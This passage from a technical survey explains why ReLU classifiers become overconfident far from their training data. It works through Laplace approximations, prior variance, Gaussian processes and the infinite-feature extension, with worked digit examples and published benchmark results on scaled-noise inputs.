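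Full covariance matrices take a lot of memory, so many implementations keep only the variance of each coordinate. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade et al., 2026) uses this diagonal version in current transformers, where full covariances would need at least a thousand times more memory. The diagonal version can overestimate or underestimate mᵀCm. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the exact value is 0.8 for weights (2, −2) and 15.2 for weights (2, 2), but the diagonal version gives 8 for both.

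Such errors build up when a method propagates variance through many layers, as Wieczorek and colleagues note. They correct for this with scaling factors fitted on held-out examples. These factors can match the variance to the error near the data, but are not guaranteed to do so elsewhere. In their method, uncertainty can also change the mean, because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation whose expected square is larger when the coordinates are uncertain. If that standard deviation is 1 without uncertainty and the coordinates of a long vector have an average variance of 3, the layer divides by about 2, which roughly halves the propagated mean.

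### From variance to confidence

The classifier still has to average the sigmoid over the distribution of the logit, and that integral has no closed form even for a Gaussian. The usual approximation replaces the sigmoid with Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which has almost the same S shape. Scaling its input by √(π/8) gives both curves a slope of 1/4 at zero:

σ(a) ≈ Φ(√(π/8) · a)

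The average of Φ over a Gaussian is exact and easy to derive. Φ(b) is the probability that a standard Gaussian noise variable falls below b. Averaging over an uncertain b therefore gives the probability that the noise minus b is negative, and the difference of two independent Gaussians is another Gaussian whose variance is the sum of theirs. Converting back to a sigmoid gives

average probability ≈ σ( mean / √(1 + πv/8) )

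Kristiadi and colleagues trace this approximation to two sources. Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990), in *Sequential updating of conditional probabilities on directed graphical structures*, studied expert systems whose probability tables are imprecise and improve as cases accumulate. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a neural network should average its output over the posterior of its weights, and called the effect "moderation".

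The square root acts like a temperature that varies by input. It is 1.23 for the seven at (2, 0), lowering its confidence from 0.982 to 0.963, and 5.16 for the input at (2, 8), lowering its confidence to 0.685.

The formula treats the logit as Gaussian, which is exact if only the weights or only the embedding is uncertain and the uncertain one has a Gaussian distribution. If both are uncertain, the logit is a sum of products of Gaussian variables. Such a product is not Gaussian, but the sum of many of them is often close to Gaussian.

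### How fast the variance has to grow

For the same embedding, at distance r from the decision boundary with a mean logit of 2r, the approximation gives the following confidences under three assumptions about how the variance depends on r.

| Distance r | Mean logit | Variance 4 | Variance r² | Variance r³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.877 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.999996 | 0.959 | 0.733 |
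| 100 | 200 | practically 1 | 0.960 | 0.579 |

If the variance grows as r^p, its square root grows as r^(p/2), and the moderated logit scales as r^(1 − p/2). The logit grows without limit when p is below 2, settles at a constant when p equals 2, and shrinks to zero when p is above 2, so confidence falls to one half only when p is above 2.

Propagating bounded embedding uncertainty therefore can't prevent asymptotic overconfidence by itself. With fixed weights, v = mᵀCm, which is at most ‖m‖² times the embedding's largest variance in any direction. If that variance is bounded, v is too, while the mean logit keeps growing. Holding confidence at 0.75 in the example would require the embedding's standard deviation along the weight vector to be about 1.45 times r. At r = 100, the encoder would have to output a standard deviation of about 145, wide enough to include both classes.

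Adding uncertain weights changes the limit, but only through uᵀSu, which grows with r². The two terms that involve C stay bounded, so they become negligible in comparison. Bounded embedding uncertainty can still matter at moderate distances and in networks whose normalised embeddings limit the mean logit. If the mean logit can't exceed 4, a variance of 16 lowers the confidence at that maximum from 0.982 to 0.815.

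### The limits for Gaussian weights

Weight uncertainty produces the quadratic case, which is where the two-class theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues get their limit below 1. With a Gaussian over the head's weights alone, as an input x moves away along a ray, the limit of its confidence is at most

σ( ‖m‖ / √(π λ_min(S) / 8) )

where λ_min(S) is the smallest eigenvalue of S, the variance in the direction that the posterior determines best. In the linear region where the ray ends, the embedding of αx is αq plus a constant, for some vector q. The mean logit then grows as α · mᵀq and its standard deviation as α · √(qᵀSq). The factor α cancels, which leaves

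|mᵀq| / √(π qᵀSq / 8)

The numerator is at most ‖m‖‖q‖, and qᵀSq is at least λ_min(S)‖q‖². Dividing gives the bound.

For a Gaussian over all the weights, with covariance Σ, the proof first replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The bound becomes

σ( ‖g‖ / (s_min(J) · √(π λ_min(Σ) / 8)) )

Here g is the slope of the logit with respect to the input in the last region, J contains the derivatives of g with respect to the weights, and s_min(J) is the smallest singular value of J. Neither theorem requires the Gaussian to be a Bayesian posterior.

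Both bounds can be so close to 1 that they are useless. In the digit example, λ_min(S) is 0.01, and the bound for the head differs from 1 only in the fourteenth decimal place. An input reaches that bound if its embedding moves along the first axis, because the data determined the first weight well. The limit is 0.960 along the direction (1, 1) and 0.689 along (1, 4). The variance of r² in the table corresponds to a variance of 1 for the first weight, as if the labels had provided almost no information about it.

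Making more layers uncertain doesn't change the growth rate. Without constant terms, multiplying the input of a ReLU network by α multiplies its logit by α, whatever the weights are. As α grows, the probability from each network in the posterior therefore approaches 0 or 1, and the exact average for each class tends to the share of the posterior that predicts that class. Constant terms don't prevent this, since they become negligible next to a large input. If 96% of the posterior's networks predict "seven" along some ray, the limit for "seven" is 0.96. The sigmoid approximation slightly underestimates such limits. For a variance of r², it gives 0.961, while the exact limit is 0.977.

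The theorems also don't imply that confidence falls with distance. For networks without constant terms, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that confidence eventually rises towards its limit. The r² column shows this pattern, with confidence of 0.924 at r = 2, where the training data are, and 0.960 at r = 100.

The correction doesn't move the two-class decision boundary. Dividing the mean logit by a positive square root can't change its sign, and a logit of 0 stays 0. If the Gaussian has its mean at the trained weights, every predicted label stays the same, and so does the accuracy. With more classes, a common extension of the approximation divides each logit by its own square root, which can change the predicted class. For example, a logit of 3 with a variance of 20 becomes 1.01 and falls below a logit of 2 with no variance.

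### The role of prior variance

The covariance of the weights has to come from somewhere. A Laplace approximation takes it from the curvature of the training loss around the trained weights. With H for that curvature and a Gaussian prior of variance σ₀² on every weight,

S = (I/σ₀² + H)⁻¹

A last-layer Laplace approximation applies this to the head only, so it needs no retraining.

Each training example with embedding z adds p(1 − p) · zzᵀ to H, where p is its predicted probability. If every training digit has embedding (2, 0) or (−2, 0), each adds 0.071 to the curvature for the first weight and nothing for the second. With σ₀² = 1, about 1,400 digits reduce the first weight's variance to 0.01, while the second keeps its prior variance of 1. These are the values of S used above.

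In a direction with curvature λ, the variance is 1/(1/σ₀² + λ). A wider prior can't raise it above 1/λ, but where λ is zero, the variance is σ₀². Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never increases as σ₀² grows, and that it returns to the point estimate's confidence as σ₀² shrinks to zero. A wide prior therefore seems safest far from the data, but it also lowers confidence near the data, even when the label is clear. For a legible seven at (2, 0.5), slightly off the axis, confidence falls from 0.978 with σ₀² = 1 to 0.771 with σ₀² = 100.

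Held-out examples lie near the training data, so choosing σ₀² by their likelihood doesn't settle how confident the classifier should be far away. Kristiadi and colleagues choose σ₀² by balancing held-out likelihood against nearly uniform (high-entropy) predictions on noise images. The theorem holds for any positive σ₀², but how low confidence falls far from the training data depends partly on this tuning with noise images.

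### Why the infinite-feature extension uses cubic growth

Confidence falls to 1/K only if the variance grows faster than r². Kristiadi and colleagues obtain this growth by adding infinitely many ReLU units along each input coordinate.

Take one coordinate x and place ReLU units along it, so that the unit at position c outputs x − c once x exceeds c. Give each unit an independent random weight with mean zero and a variance proportional to the spacing between units. As the spacing shrinks, the variance of the weighted sum at x becomes

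∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

Each active unit's output grows linearly with x, so its variance grows quadratically. The number of active units also grows with x, which makes the total variance cubic. If the units stop at c = 1, the variance grows only quadratically beyond that point. At x = 10, the variance is about 90 if the units stop at 1 and 333 if they continue forever. At x = 100, it is about 9,900 in the first case and 333,333 in the second. An ordinary network has finitely many units, so beyond some x no new ones become active.

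The extension uses units facing in both directions along every input coordinate and averages their variances, so one extreme coordinate is enough to create uncertainty. Kristiadi and colleagues add the resulting zero-mean Gaussian process to the logits of a trained Bayesian network, which leaves the mean logits unchanged. They prove that the variance grows cubically along every ray and that the probability of each of the K classes tends to 1/K. Their proof covers any number of classes, unlike the earlier two-class theorems, but it too relies on a linearised network and the extended sigmoid approximation.

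The exponent 3 is linked to ReLU units, but any power above 2 would give the same limit. Kristiadi and colleagues note that other known kernels also grow faster than quadratically. With cubic growth, the moderated logit shrinks only as 1/√r, so convergence is slow. In the example, the confidence is still 0.525 at r = 1,000.

The added variance is zero at the origin and tiny near it, so the extension can leave predictions near centred training data almost unchanged. But because the variance depends only on distance from the origin, not on where the training examples are, a gap between two clusters near the origin also gets almost no extra uncertainty. To improve uncertainty estimates at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues apply the same construction to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar input may lie further from the data. Feature collapse can cancel the variance added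 there, leaving only the variance computed from the raw input. That variance depends on pixel-by-pixel distance, and valid images are never far enough from the origin for its cubic growth to dominate.

### Where the embedding's covariance comes from

The variance formula accepts any C, whatever its origin. Three common sources give quite different results for a strange input.

A **learned variance** is an extra output of the encoder. Like the embedding's mean, it is computed with point-estimated weights, and training constrains it only where there are training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note more generally that networks trained with the usual losses have uncontrolled uncertainty away from their training data unless training includes unfamiliar inputs.

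Many encoders output the logarithm of the variance so that the variance stays positive. In a ReLU encoder, that logarithm is linear in distance far along a ray, for the same reason that the logit is. A slope of 0.05 per unit multiplies the variance by 148 over a distance of 100, and a slope of −0.05 divides it by 148. With a positive slope, the variance grows exponentially and eventually outgrows the mean logit, so confidence falls to one half, whereas with a negative slope the embedding uncertainty vanishes. No distant training examples determine which slope the encoder has. If the encoder instead outputs the variance through a function that becomes linear for large values, the variance grows at most linearly, which is too slow to bring confidence down to one half.

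An **inferred posterior** comes from a model of how embeddings produce inputs. Bayes' rule then gives the embeddings that are plausible for the observed input. In the simplest such model, one embedding coordinate has a prior variance of 1, and an image provides n independent measurements of it, each with noise variance 1. The posterior variance is

1 / (1 + n)

The representation of a sharp image with 16 usable measurements has a variance of 0.059. The variance rises to 0.5 for a badly smudged image with one measurement, and to the prior variance of 1 for a blank image. Uncertainty should increase in this way as image quality falls.

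The formula for the posterior variance doesn't include the measured values. If all 16 measurements equal 100, which no digit would produce, the posterior mean is 94 and the variance is still 0.059. With a weight of 2, the logit has mean 188 and variance 0.24, so the classifier is practically certain. In this model, the posterior is wide only when the input contains little information. In nonlinear models, its width can also depend on the measured values, but Bayes' rule doesn't require it to grow as those values become stranger.

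A **Gaussian process** with a distance-based kernel does react to strangeness. Take the RBF kernel with a length scale ℓ and a prior variance of 1, and suppose there is one noise-free training input at distance d. The posterior variance is

1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)

The variance is 0 at the training input, 0.63 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away. With many training inputs, each one lowers the variance near it. D'Angelo and Henning describe the resulting variance as roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

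This variance is also bounded, because it never exceeds its prior value. If the process supplies only the covariance and a ReLU encoder supplies the mean, v = mᵀCm is at most 4 in the digit example, and confidence goes to 1, as in the corresponding column of the table. The remedy works if the process also supplies the mean, because the posterior mean returns to its prior value of zero away from the data. The logit's mean then goes to zero and the confidence becomes one half, for essentially the same reason as in an RBF network with fixed weights.

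The process also needs a meaningful measure of distance. On pairs of handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning found unfamiliar images that were closer to the training images, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were. A length scale short enough to make predictions uncertain on those unfamiliar images also makes them uncertain on those test digits, so no single setting handles both. Measuring distance between embeddings may help, provided the encoder hasn't mapped unfamiliar images to nearly the same embeddings as familiar ones.

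### Whether exact Bayesian inference is uncertain far away

D'Angelo and Henning argue that even exact inference is uncertain far from the data only if the prior makes it so, which means the remaining overconfidence need not come from crude approximations of the posterior. In their thought experiment, the prior contains only two functions, which differ at every input. Data from a small region are enough to rule out one of them, and the learner is then certain everywhere, including where it has seen no data. This happens even though the inference is exact, because the prior contains no functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

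A neural network can represent a very large set of functions, but its architecture and the prior on its weights determine how much those functions disagree, and where. To separate this effect from approximation error, D'Angelo and Henning used infinitely wide networks, for which a Gaussian process gives the exact posterior in regression. The kernel of a ReLU network doesn't behave like a measure of distance, and its prior variance depends on the input's norm. In two-dimensional examples, the resulting uncertainty didn't match where the training data lay. When the training points formed two concentric rings, for instance, uncertainty didn't rise properly in the empty centre or between the rings. Finite networks behaved similarly when D'Angelo and Henning sampled their weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior given enough time. *Understanding the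 Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports a similar result on a one-dimensional function, where a ReLU network sampled this way showed none of the expected rise in uncertainty in regions left out of training.

This is compatible with the theorems above, which concern the limit along a ray and do not cover gaps between clusters. How the variance grows also depends on the prior. The variance is quadratic under a prior with finitely many ReLU units, cubic under one with infinitely many along each coordinate, and bounded under an RBF kernel. The infinite-feature extension succeeds by changing the prior, which supports the objection.

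One response is to build a stationary prior into the network, meaning one in which the covariance between two outputs depends only on the difference between their inputs. Typical stationary priors treat every location alike and return to the same uncertainty wherever there are no data nearby. *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (2020) achieves local stationarity by replacing the ReLU with functions that imitate the Matérn kernels, a standard family for Gaussian processes. *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (2021) extends stationarity to the whole input space.

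A cosine unit shows why periodic functions work. Let the unit output cos(wx + b), with b equally likely to be any angle. Averaging over b gives

E[cos(wx + b) · cos(wx′ + b)] = ½ cos(w(x − x′))

which depends only on x − x′. If w is Gaussian, averaging over it as well yields the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning themselves found that networks with cosine units had the desired uncertainty on low-dimensional problems. The exact correspondence requires an infinitely wide hidden layer, however, and it doesn't make pixel distances any more meaningful.

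Another reply is to specify the prior directly as a distribution over functions and train the network to match it. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) does this with Gaussian process priors. Training can compare the network with the prior only at chosen inputs, and in the image experiments this choice strongly affected how well the network detected unfamiliar images. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) acknowledges that a network matched to a Gaussian process in one region may be too confident or too uncertain outside it. D'Angelo and Henning compare choosing those inputs to training on examples of unfamiliar data. The comparison seems fair, because both require anticipating where the unfamiliar inputs will be.

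A prior that guarantees uncertainty everywhere can also make predictions worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a periodic kernel. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty no longer indicated where the data were. Confidence far from the data is justified if the function really is periodic, but the RBF kernel is still preferable when the aim is to flag every unfamiliar input.

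*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that a posterior collapses to a point as data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In its demonstration, a last-layer Laplace approximation was trained to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it approached the point estimate and became worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

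The argument doesn't hold for the digit classifier's second weight, whose variance stays at its prior value however many training digits are added. But real embeddings usually vary at least slightly in every direction. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.01 among the training digits, about 570,000 digits are enough to halve that weight's variance, even though they cover almost none of the direction. Weight uncertainty should therefore help most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that with at most 5,000 training images of digits or photographs, Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than the corresponding scores from point estimates.

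## Experiments that move inputs far away on purpose

The theorems don't specify how far an input must move before its confidence gets close to the limit. An experimenter can measure this by multiplying an input by larger and larger factors and recording the confidence. The experimenter controls the distance, which is never possible with an unfamiliar photograph, but the test is less realistic because an image multiplied by 100 has pixel values that no camera produces.

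### How much scaling makes a network certain

Hein and colleagues generated 10,000 noise images, with pixel values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. For each image, they searched for the smallest factor, starting at 1, by which they could multiply the pixel values to raise an ordinary network's confidence to 99.9%. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST to 28.1 for one trained on SVHN.

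They also clipped the scaled images to the valid range, so every value above 1 became 1. At a scaling factor of 28.1, this made about 96% of the pixels fully bright. On all four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%. Extreme confidence therefore also occurs when all pixel values are valid.

Some inputs have a coordinate with no upper limit, such as time. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) predicts a patient's condition from a brain-scan measurement and the time of the prediction, and extends the ReLU theorem to inputs in which only the time grows. The fixed coordinates add a constant to each unit in the first layer, so one can treat them as part of that layer's bias and apply the original theorem to time alone. On synthetic and real data, predictions had reached their limiting values by a few years beyond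 the observed time points.

*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared methods on two-class problems and found the same contrast between near and far inputs. All the methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar data. On inputs outside the training distribution, every fully connected ReLU network gave extreme probabilities, while a Gaussian process classifier and another nonparametric Bayesian model stayed near 0.5.

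The theorem doesn't cover smooth alternatives to the ReLU, such as the GELU, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, so the network's output probably diverged on both sides because a trained network contains units that grow in each direction.

### What training on noise prevents

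Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give uniform predictions on noise. Half of each training batch was noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the images and stretching their contrast. In a stronger version, an optimiser first changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, and training then lowered confidence on the changed images.

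On fresh noise of the same kind, the simple version cut the CIFAR-10 network's mean maximum confidence from 82.5% to the ideal 10.0%. On noise that an optimiser had altered, mean maximum confidence was still 98.5% with the simple version but 11.2% with the worst-case version. Neither version raised the test error, which was 8.87% with ordinary training and with simple noise training, and 8.44% with worst-case training.

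The scaling test gave more mixed results.

| Training set | Median factor, ordinary training | Median factor, worst-case noise training | Clipped images above 95% confidence, ordinary | Clipped images above 95% confidence, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

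For CIFAR-100, noise training removed the overconfidence on clipped images without changing the median factor. The MNIST factor is so large that the limit has no practical importance for that network, but this may not hold for other networks trained the same way. Kristiadi and colleagues applied the worst-case method to the same datasets and tested the networks on noise scaled by 2,000. Their MNIST network had a mean confidence of 100.0% and their SVHN network only 17.9%, roughly the opposite of what one would expect from the table. Noise training constrains a network only where the noise is, so the network's behaviour much further out may vary between training runs.

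Outlier exposure, which trains networks to give uniform predictions on a large set of unrelated real images, didn't help at this distance either. The networks' mean confidence on the scaled noise was at least 99.1% for all four datasets.

### Two classes, with noise scaled by 100

Kristiadi and colleagues designed their main test to match their two-class theorem. From each dataset they took the two classes that were hardest to tell apart, trained a ReLU network on them, and applied a last-layer Laplace approximation. The faraway inputs were 2,000 uniform noise images multiplied by 100. Each cell in the table gives the point estimate's result first and the last-layer method's second.

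| Classes taken from | Mean confidence on familiar images | Mean confidence on scaled noise | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% → 79.4% | 100.0% → 67.5% | 0.002 → 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% → 76.4% | 98.9% → 50.6% | 0.113 → 0.995 |
| SVHN | 99.4% → 80.7% | 98.8% → 51.2% | 0.505 → 0.998 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% → 66.7% | 100.0% → 53.5% | 0.015 → 0.936 |

An AUROC of 0.002 means the MNIST point estimate was almost always more confident about noise than about digits, so a confidence threshold would reject the digits and keep the noise. Temperature scaling left the mean confidence on noise between 95.9% and 100.0%. On the CIFAR-100 pair, it lowered confidence on familiar images to 74.5% but left confidence on noise at 100.0%.

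The last-layer method also lowered confidence on familiar images, by 18 to 28 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall, because the method predicts the same labels as the point estimate. For a single digit, a drop from 0.999 to 0.794 requires a logit variance of about 64. That is a standard deviation of 8, larger than the logit's mean of 6.9, even though the network was trained on thousands of such images.

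Some of this reduction can be useful, because point estimates are often overconfident near the data too. In the versions with all the classes, the last-layer method reduced expected calibration error from 13.1% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, from 10.1% to 5.2% on SVHN and from 8.1% to 4.8% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, it rose from 6.7% to 6.9%.

In a test on two-dimensional toy data, Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the Laplace covariance with one that has the same variance in every direction and so contains no information about the training data. Confidence far from the training data still levelled off below 1, but predictions near the data no longer followed the structure of the classes. Any spread in the weights can therefore limit confidence far away, but the covariance must reflect where the data are to keep confidence high near them.

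### All the classes, with noise scaled by 2,000

The theorem covers only two-class problems, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested whether its conclusion also holds for the full ten-class and hundred-class problems. They compared the last-layer method with two Laplace approximations over all layers and with deep kernel learning, which trains an encoder together with a Gaussian process head. The diagonal Laplace approximation ignores correlations between weights, while the Kronecker-factored version keeps many of them by writing each layer's curvature as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. Each cell gives mean confidence on familiar test images, then on scaled noise.

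| Training set | Point estimate | Last-layer Laplace | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker | Deep kernel learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 100.0 | 98.4 / 99.9 | 84.5 / 84.9 | 92.9 / 55.6 | 99.6 / 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 / 98.7 | 92.8 / 17.4 | 88.4 / 60.7 | 86.5 / 61.8 | 97.5 / 56.5 |
| SVHN | 98.5 / 98.7 | 93.2 / 27.5 | 88.8 / 60.8 | 90.8 / 62.4 | 98.6 / 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 / 99.5 | 74.6 / 5.9 | 76.4 / 41.5 | 73.4 / 37.1 | 80.5 / 43.1 |

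On three datasets, the last-layer method lowered confidence on noise much more than either all-layer method, while lowering confidence on familiar images by only 4 to 7 points. On MNIST, it barely changed confidence on noise, and its AUROC was 0.096, compared with 0.973 for the Kronecker-factored method.

The MNIST result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that confidence has a limit below 1, and only for two classes. Far along a ray, confidence approaches the share of weight samples that agree on the class, so 99.9% confidence means that nearly every sampled head predicted the same class for a given noise image.

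Kristiadi and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network's architecture and training gave the weights' covariance very small eigenvalues. The small drop in confidence on familiar digits, from 99.2% to 98.4%, is consistent with a narrow posterior. But the architecture can't be the whole explanation, because the same one, a small convolutional network called LeNet, reached 67.5% in the two-class test.

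Restricting the uncertainty to the last layer isn't a full explanation either. For an MNIST network trained with outlier exposure, the last-layer method lowered confidence on the scaled noise from 99.9% to 66.0%. For an MNIST network trained on worst-case noise, all three Laplace methods failed, with confidences of 99.9% or 100.0%.

How the prior variance was chosen may explain the second case. Kristiadi and colleagues tuned it partly to make predictions on unscaled noise more uniform, and a noise-trained network already gives nearly uniform predictions there. A wider prior would then gain almost nothing on the noise and worsen the fit to familiar images. But by the same reasoning, the last-layer method should also have failed on CIFAR-10, where it lowered a noise-trained network's confidence from 100.0% to 16.0%, so the cause of the MNIST failure is still unclear. A developer can't assume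 that the method works far from the data without testing the particular network.

Deep kernel learning avoided the MNIST failure, and its confidence on familiar images stayed close to the point estimate's. However, its confidence on noise was still between 43% and 59%, well above the ideal of 10% (1% for CIFAR-100). Unlike a Laplace approximation, it also requires retraining.

The last-layer method predicts much faster than the all-layer methods because it runs the encoder only once, while they run the whole network for each of 20 weight samples. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.2 seconds with the point estimate, 1.7 seconds with the last-layer method, 100 seconds with the diagonal method and 151 seconds with the Kronecker-factored one. Fitting the posterior took 23 seconds for the last-layer and diagonal methods and 78 seconds for the Kronecker-factored one.

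### The infinite-feature extension at the same distance

In theory, the infinite-feature extension lowers confidence to 1/K far from the data. Kristiadi and colleagues first tested this by scaling familiar test images. The last-layer method's confidence levelled off above 1/K without the extension, most severely on MNIST. Adding the extension brought confidence down to 1/K at fairly small scaling factors and had little effect on the unscaled images.

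They also added the extension to three other methods and tested them on noise scaled by 2,000. One of the three, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, without → with extension | SVHN, without → with extension |
|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 64.5% → 29.9% | 63.4% → 27.5% |
| SWAG | 63.5% → 29.3% | 50.2% → 27.5% |
| Deep kernel learning | 46.4% → 22.0% | 49.1% → 22.1% |

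These confidences are well above the 10% that the theorem predicts, but sampling error can explain the difference for the first two methods. The theorem is about an exact average, while the experiment averaged only ten random samples. When the logit's variance is very large, each sample gives nearly all the probability to one class, chosen almost at random. Among ten random choices from ten classes, the most frequent class appears 2.75 times on average, which gives a confidence of 27.5%. More samples should bring the measured value closer to 10%.

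Tabular data are a more natural test because their columns often have no fixed maximum. On four regression tasks, Kristiadi and colleagues compared error bars for ordinary inputs with those for random inputs scaled by 2,000. For housing prices, adding the extension to the last-layer method barely changed the average error bar on ordinary inputs, from 0.405 to 0.407, but increased the average on faraway inputs from 823 to 2,504.

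### Choosing the prior variance with noise

In their 2020 experiments, Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly with uniform noise, then tested on the same kind of noise multiplied by 100 or 2,000. Multiplication doesn't change an input's direction, which largely determines the limit that confidence approaches as the input is scaled up. The tuning had therefore already widened the posterior for the kind of input used in the test. These results show that adjusting a single number can often make a network uncertain in directions the developer anticipated, but not that it becomes uncertain wherever there are no data.

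Scaled test images are a better check, because the tuning favours high confidence on the familiar images they come from. In the two-class problems, the last-layer method also passed this check, with confidence levelling off close to one half. The tests of the infinite-feature extension on scaled noise avoid the problem too, because Kristiadi and colleagues fixed the extension's variance in those tests instead of tuning it.

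Where they did tune the extension, they measured how the choice affects expected calibration error on familiar images (see table). The values for the last-layer method alone differ from those in the 2020 experiments, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

| Method and tuning | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace alone | 14.0% | 2.8% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
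| With extension, tuned on held-out likelihood | 15.8% | 3.6% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| With extension, also tuned on noise | 19.6% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
| With extension, also tuned on ImageNet photographs | 15.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% | 19.3% |

With noise tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 94.3% of familiar images but had a mean confidence of 85.9%. The extension has one adjustable variance per layer, and Kristiadi and colleagues explain that a single multiplier can't be large for unfamiliar inputs and small for training data close to them. The unfamiliar images used for tuning are often close to the training data, which is why tuning on ImageNet photographs did more damage than tuning on noise for three of the datasets.

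Tuning on held-out likelihood alone, without any noise inputs, can be enough to lower confidence far from the training data. On unscaled uniform noise, the MNIST network's confidence was 95.7% with the last-layer method and 15.1% after adding the extension.

The same prior variance can also give different uncertainties in ReLU networks that make identical point predictions. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its incoming weights and constant do, and doubling the embedding this way while halving the head's weights leaves every logit unchanged. In the digit classifier, this moves the unfamiliar input from (2, 8) to (4, 16). If the prior variance stays at 1, the weights' contribution to the logit variance rises from 64 to 256, and the averaged confidence falls from 0.686 to 0.598.

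Empirical Bayes, which chooses the prior variance by how well the resulting model explains the training data, doesn't generally remove this dependence. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (Pal and Rai, 2026) shows that it can select different prior variances for networks that compute the same function. To fix this, Pal and Rai rescale each network to a standard form, with a set balance between incoming and outgoing weights, before fitting the approximation. The same rescaling symmetry weakens the eigenvalue explanation for the MNIST failure, because an eigenvalue of the weights' covariance is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the embeddings it multiplies.

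### When the features can't separate near from far

Even an accurate posterior over the head's weights may not help if the encoder's features are unsuitable. In *BaCOUn*, Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder in the usual way on two-dimensional data, then sampled the head's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which ruled out a crude Gaussian approximation as the cause of any overconfidence. The resulting classifier was still confident far from the data.

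They then trained a simple classifier on the same features, with labels marking which points lay outside the data, and it still couldn't learn to separate inside from outside. A classifier using these features could draw boundaries between the classes but not a boundary around all of them. If every plausible head divides distant space in much the same way, averaging over the heads changes little. However, Kristiadi and colleagues found that a last-layer method did become uncertain far from the data in a similar toy problem, possibly because they had tuned its prior variance with noise.

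BaCOUn changes the features instead. It fits a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps the data to a Gaussian. It then samples points from a thin shell around that Gaussian and maps them back through the flow, which places them on the edge of the data. A classifier learns the original classes plus an extra class for these edge points. Finally, a Bayesian head replaces the classifier's trained head and uses the learned features.

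In one test, Guénais and colleagues used three overlapping clusters centred 2 units from the origin and measured uncertainty as the entropy of predictions on a patch where both coordinates lay between 15 and 17.5. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1.10 for a uniform one over three classes. They split the total entropy into the average entropy of the individual sampled models and a remainder that measures how much those models disagree.

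| Method | Disagreement near the data | Disagreement far away | Total entropy far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaCOUn | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian neural network, all layers | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Gaussian process | not separated | not separated | 1.1 |

Monte Carlo dropout averages the predictions of a network with randomly chosen units switched off. In this test, the individual predictions within both Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian neural network disagreed less on inputs far from the data than on inputs near it. The Bayesian network's entropy of 0.04 corresponds to a confidence of about 99%. This is below 100%, as the theorem for Gaussian weights requires, but too high to be of much use.

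BaCOUn did less well in a test on wine measurements than its headline result suggests, because it became more confident on inputs far from the training data. Guénais and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two quality ratings, then raised one standardised chemical measurement by about ten standard deviations. Disagreement among sampled heads rose more than sevenfold for BaCOUn, but fell by 44% for the Bayesian network and by 58% for an ordinary encoder with a Bayesian head. However, BaCOUn's disagreement was still only 0.007, and the average entropy of its individual heads fell from 0.308 to 0.031. Together, disagreement and average entropy give a total entropy equivalent to roughly 91% confidence on familiar wines and 99% on the altered ones.

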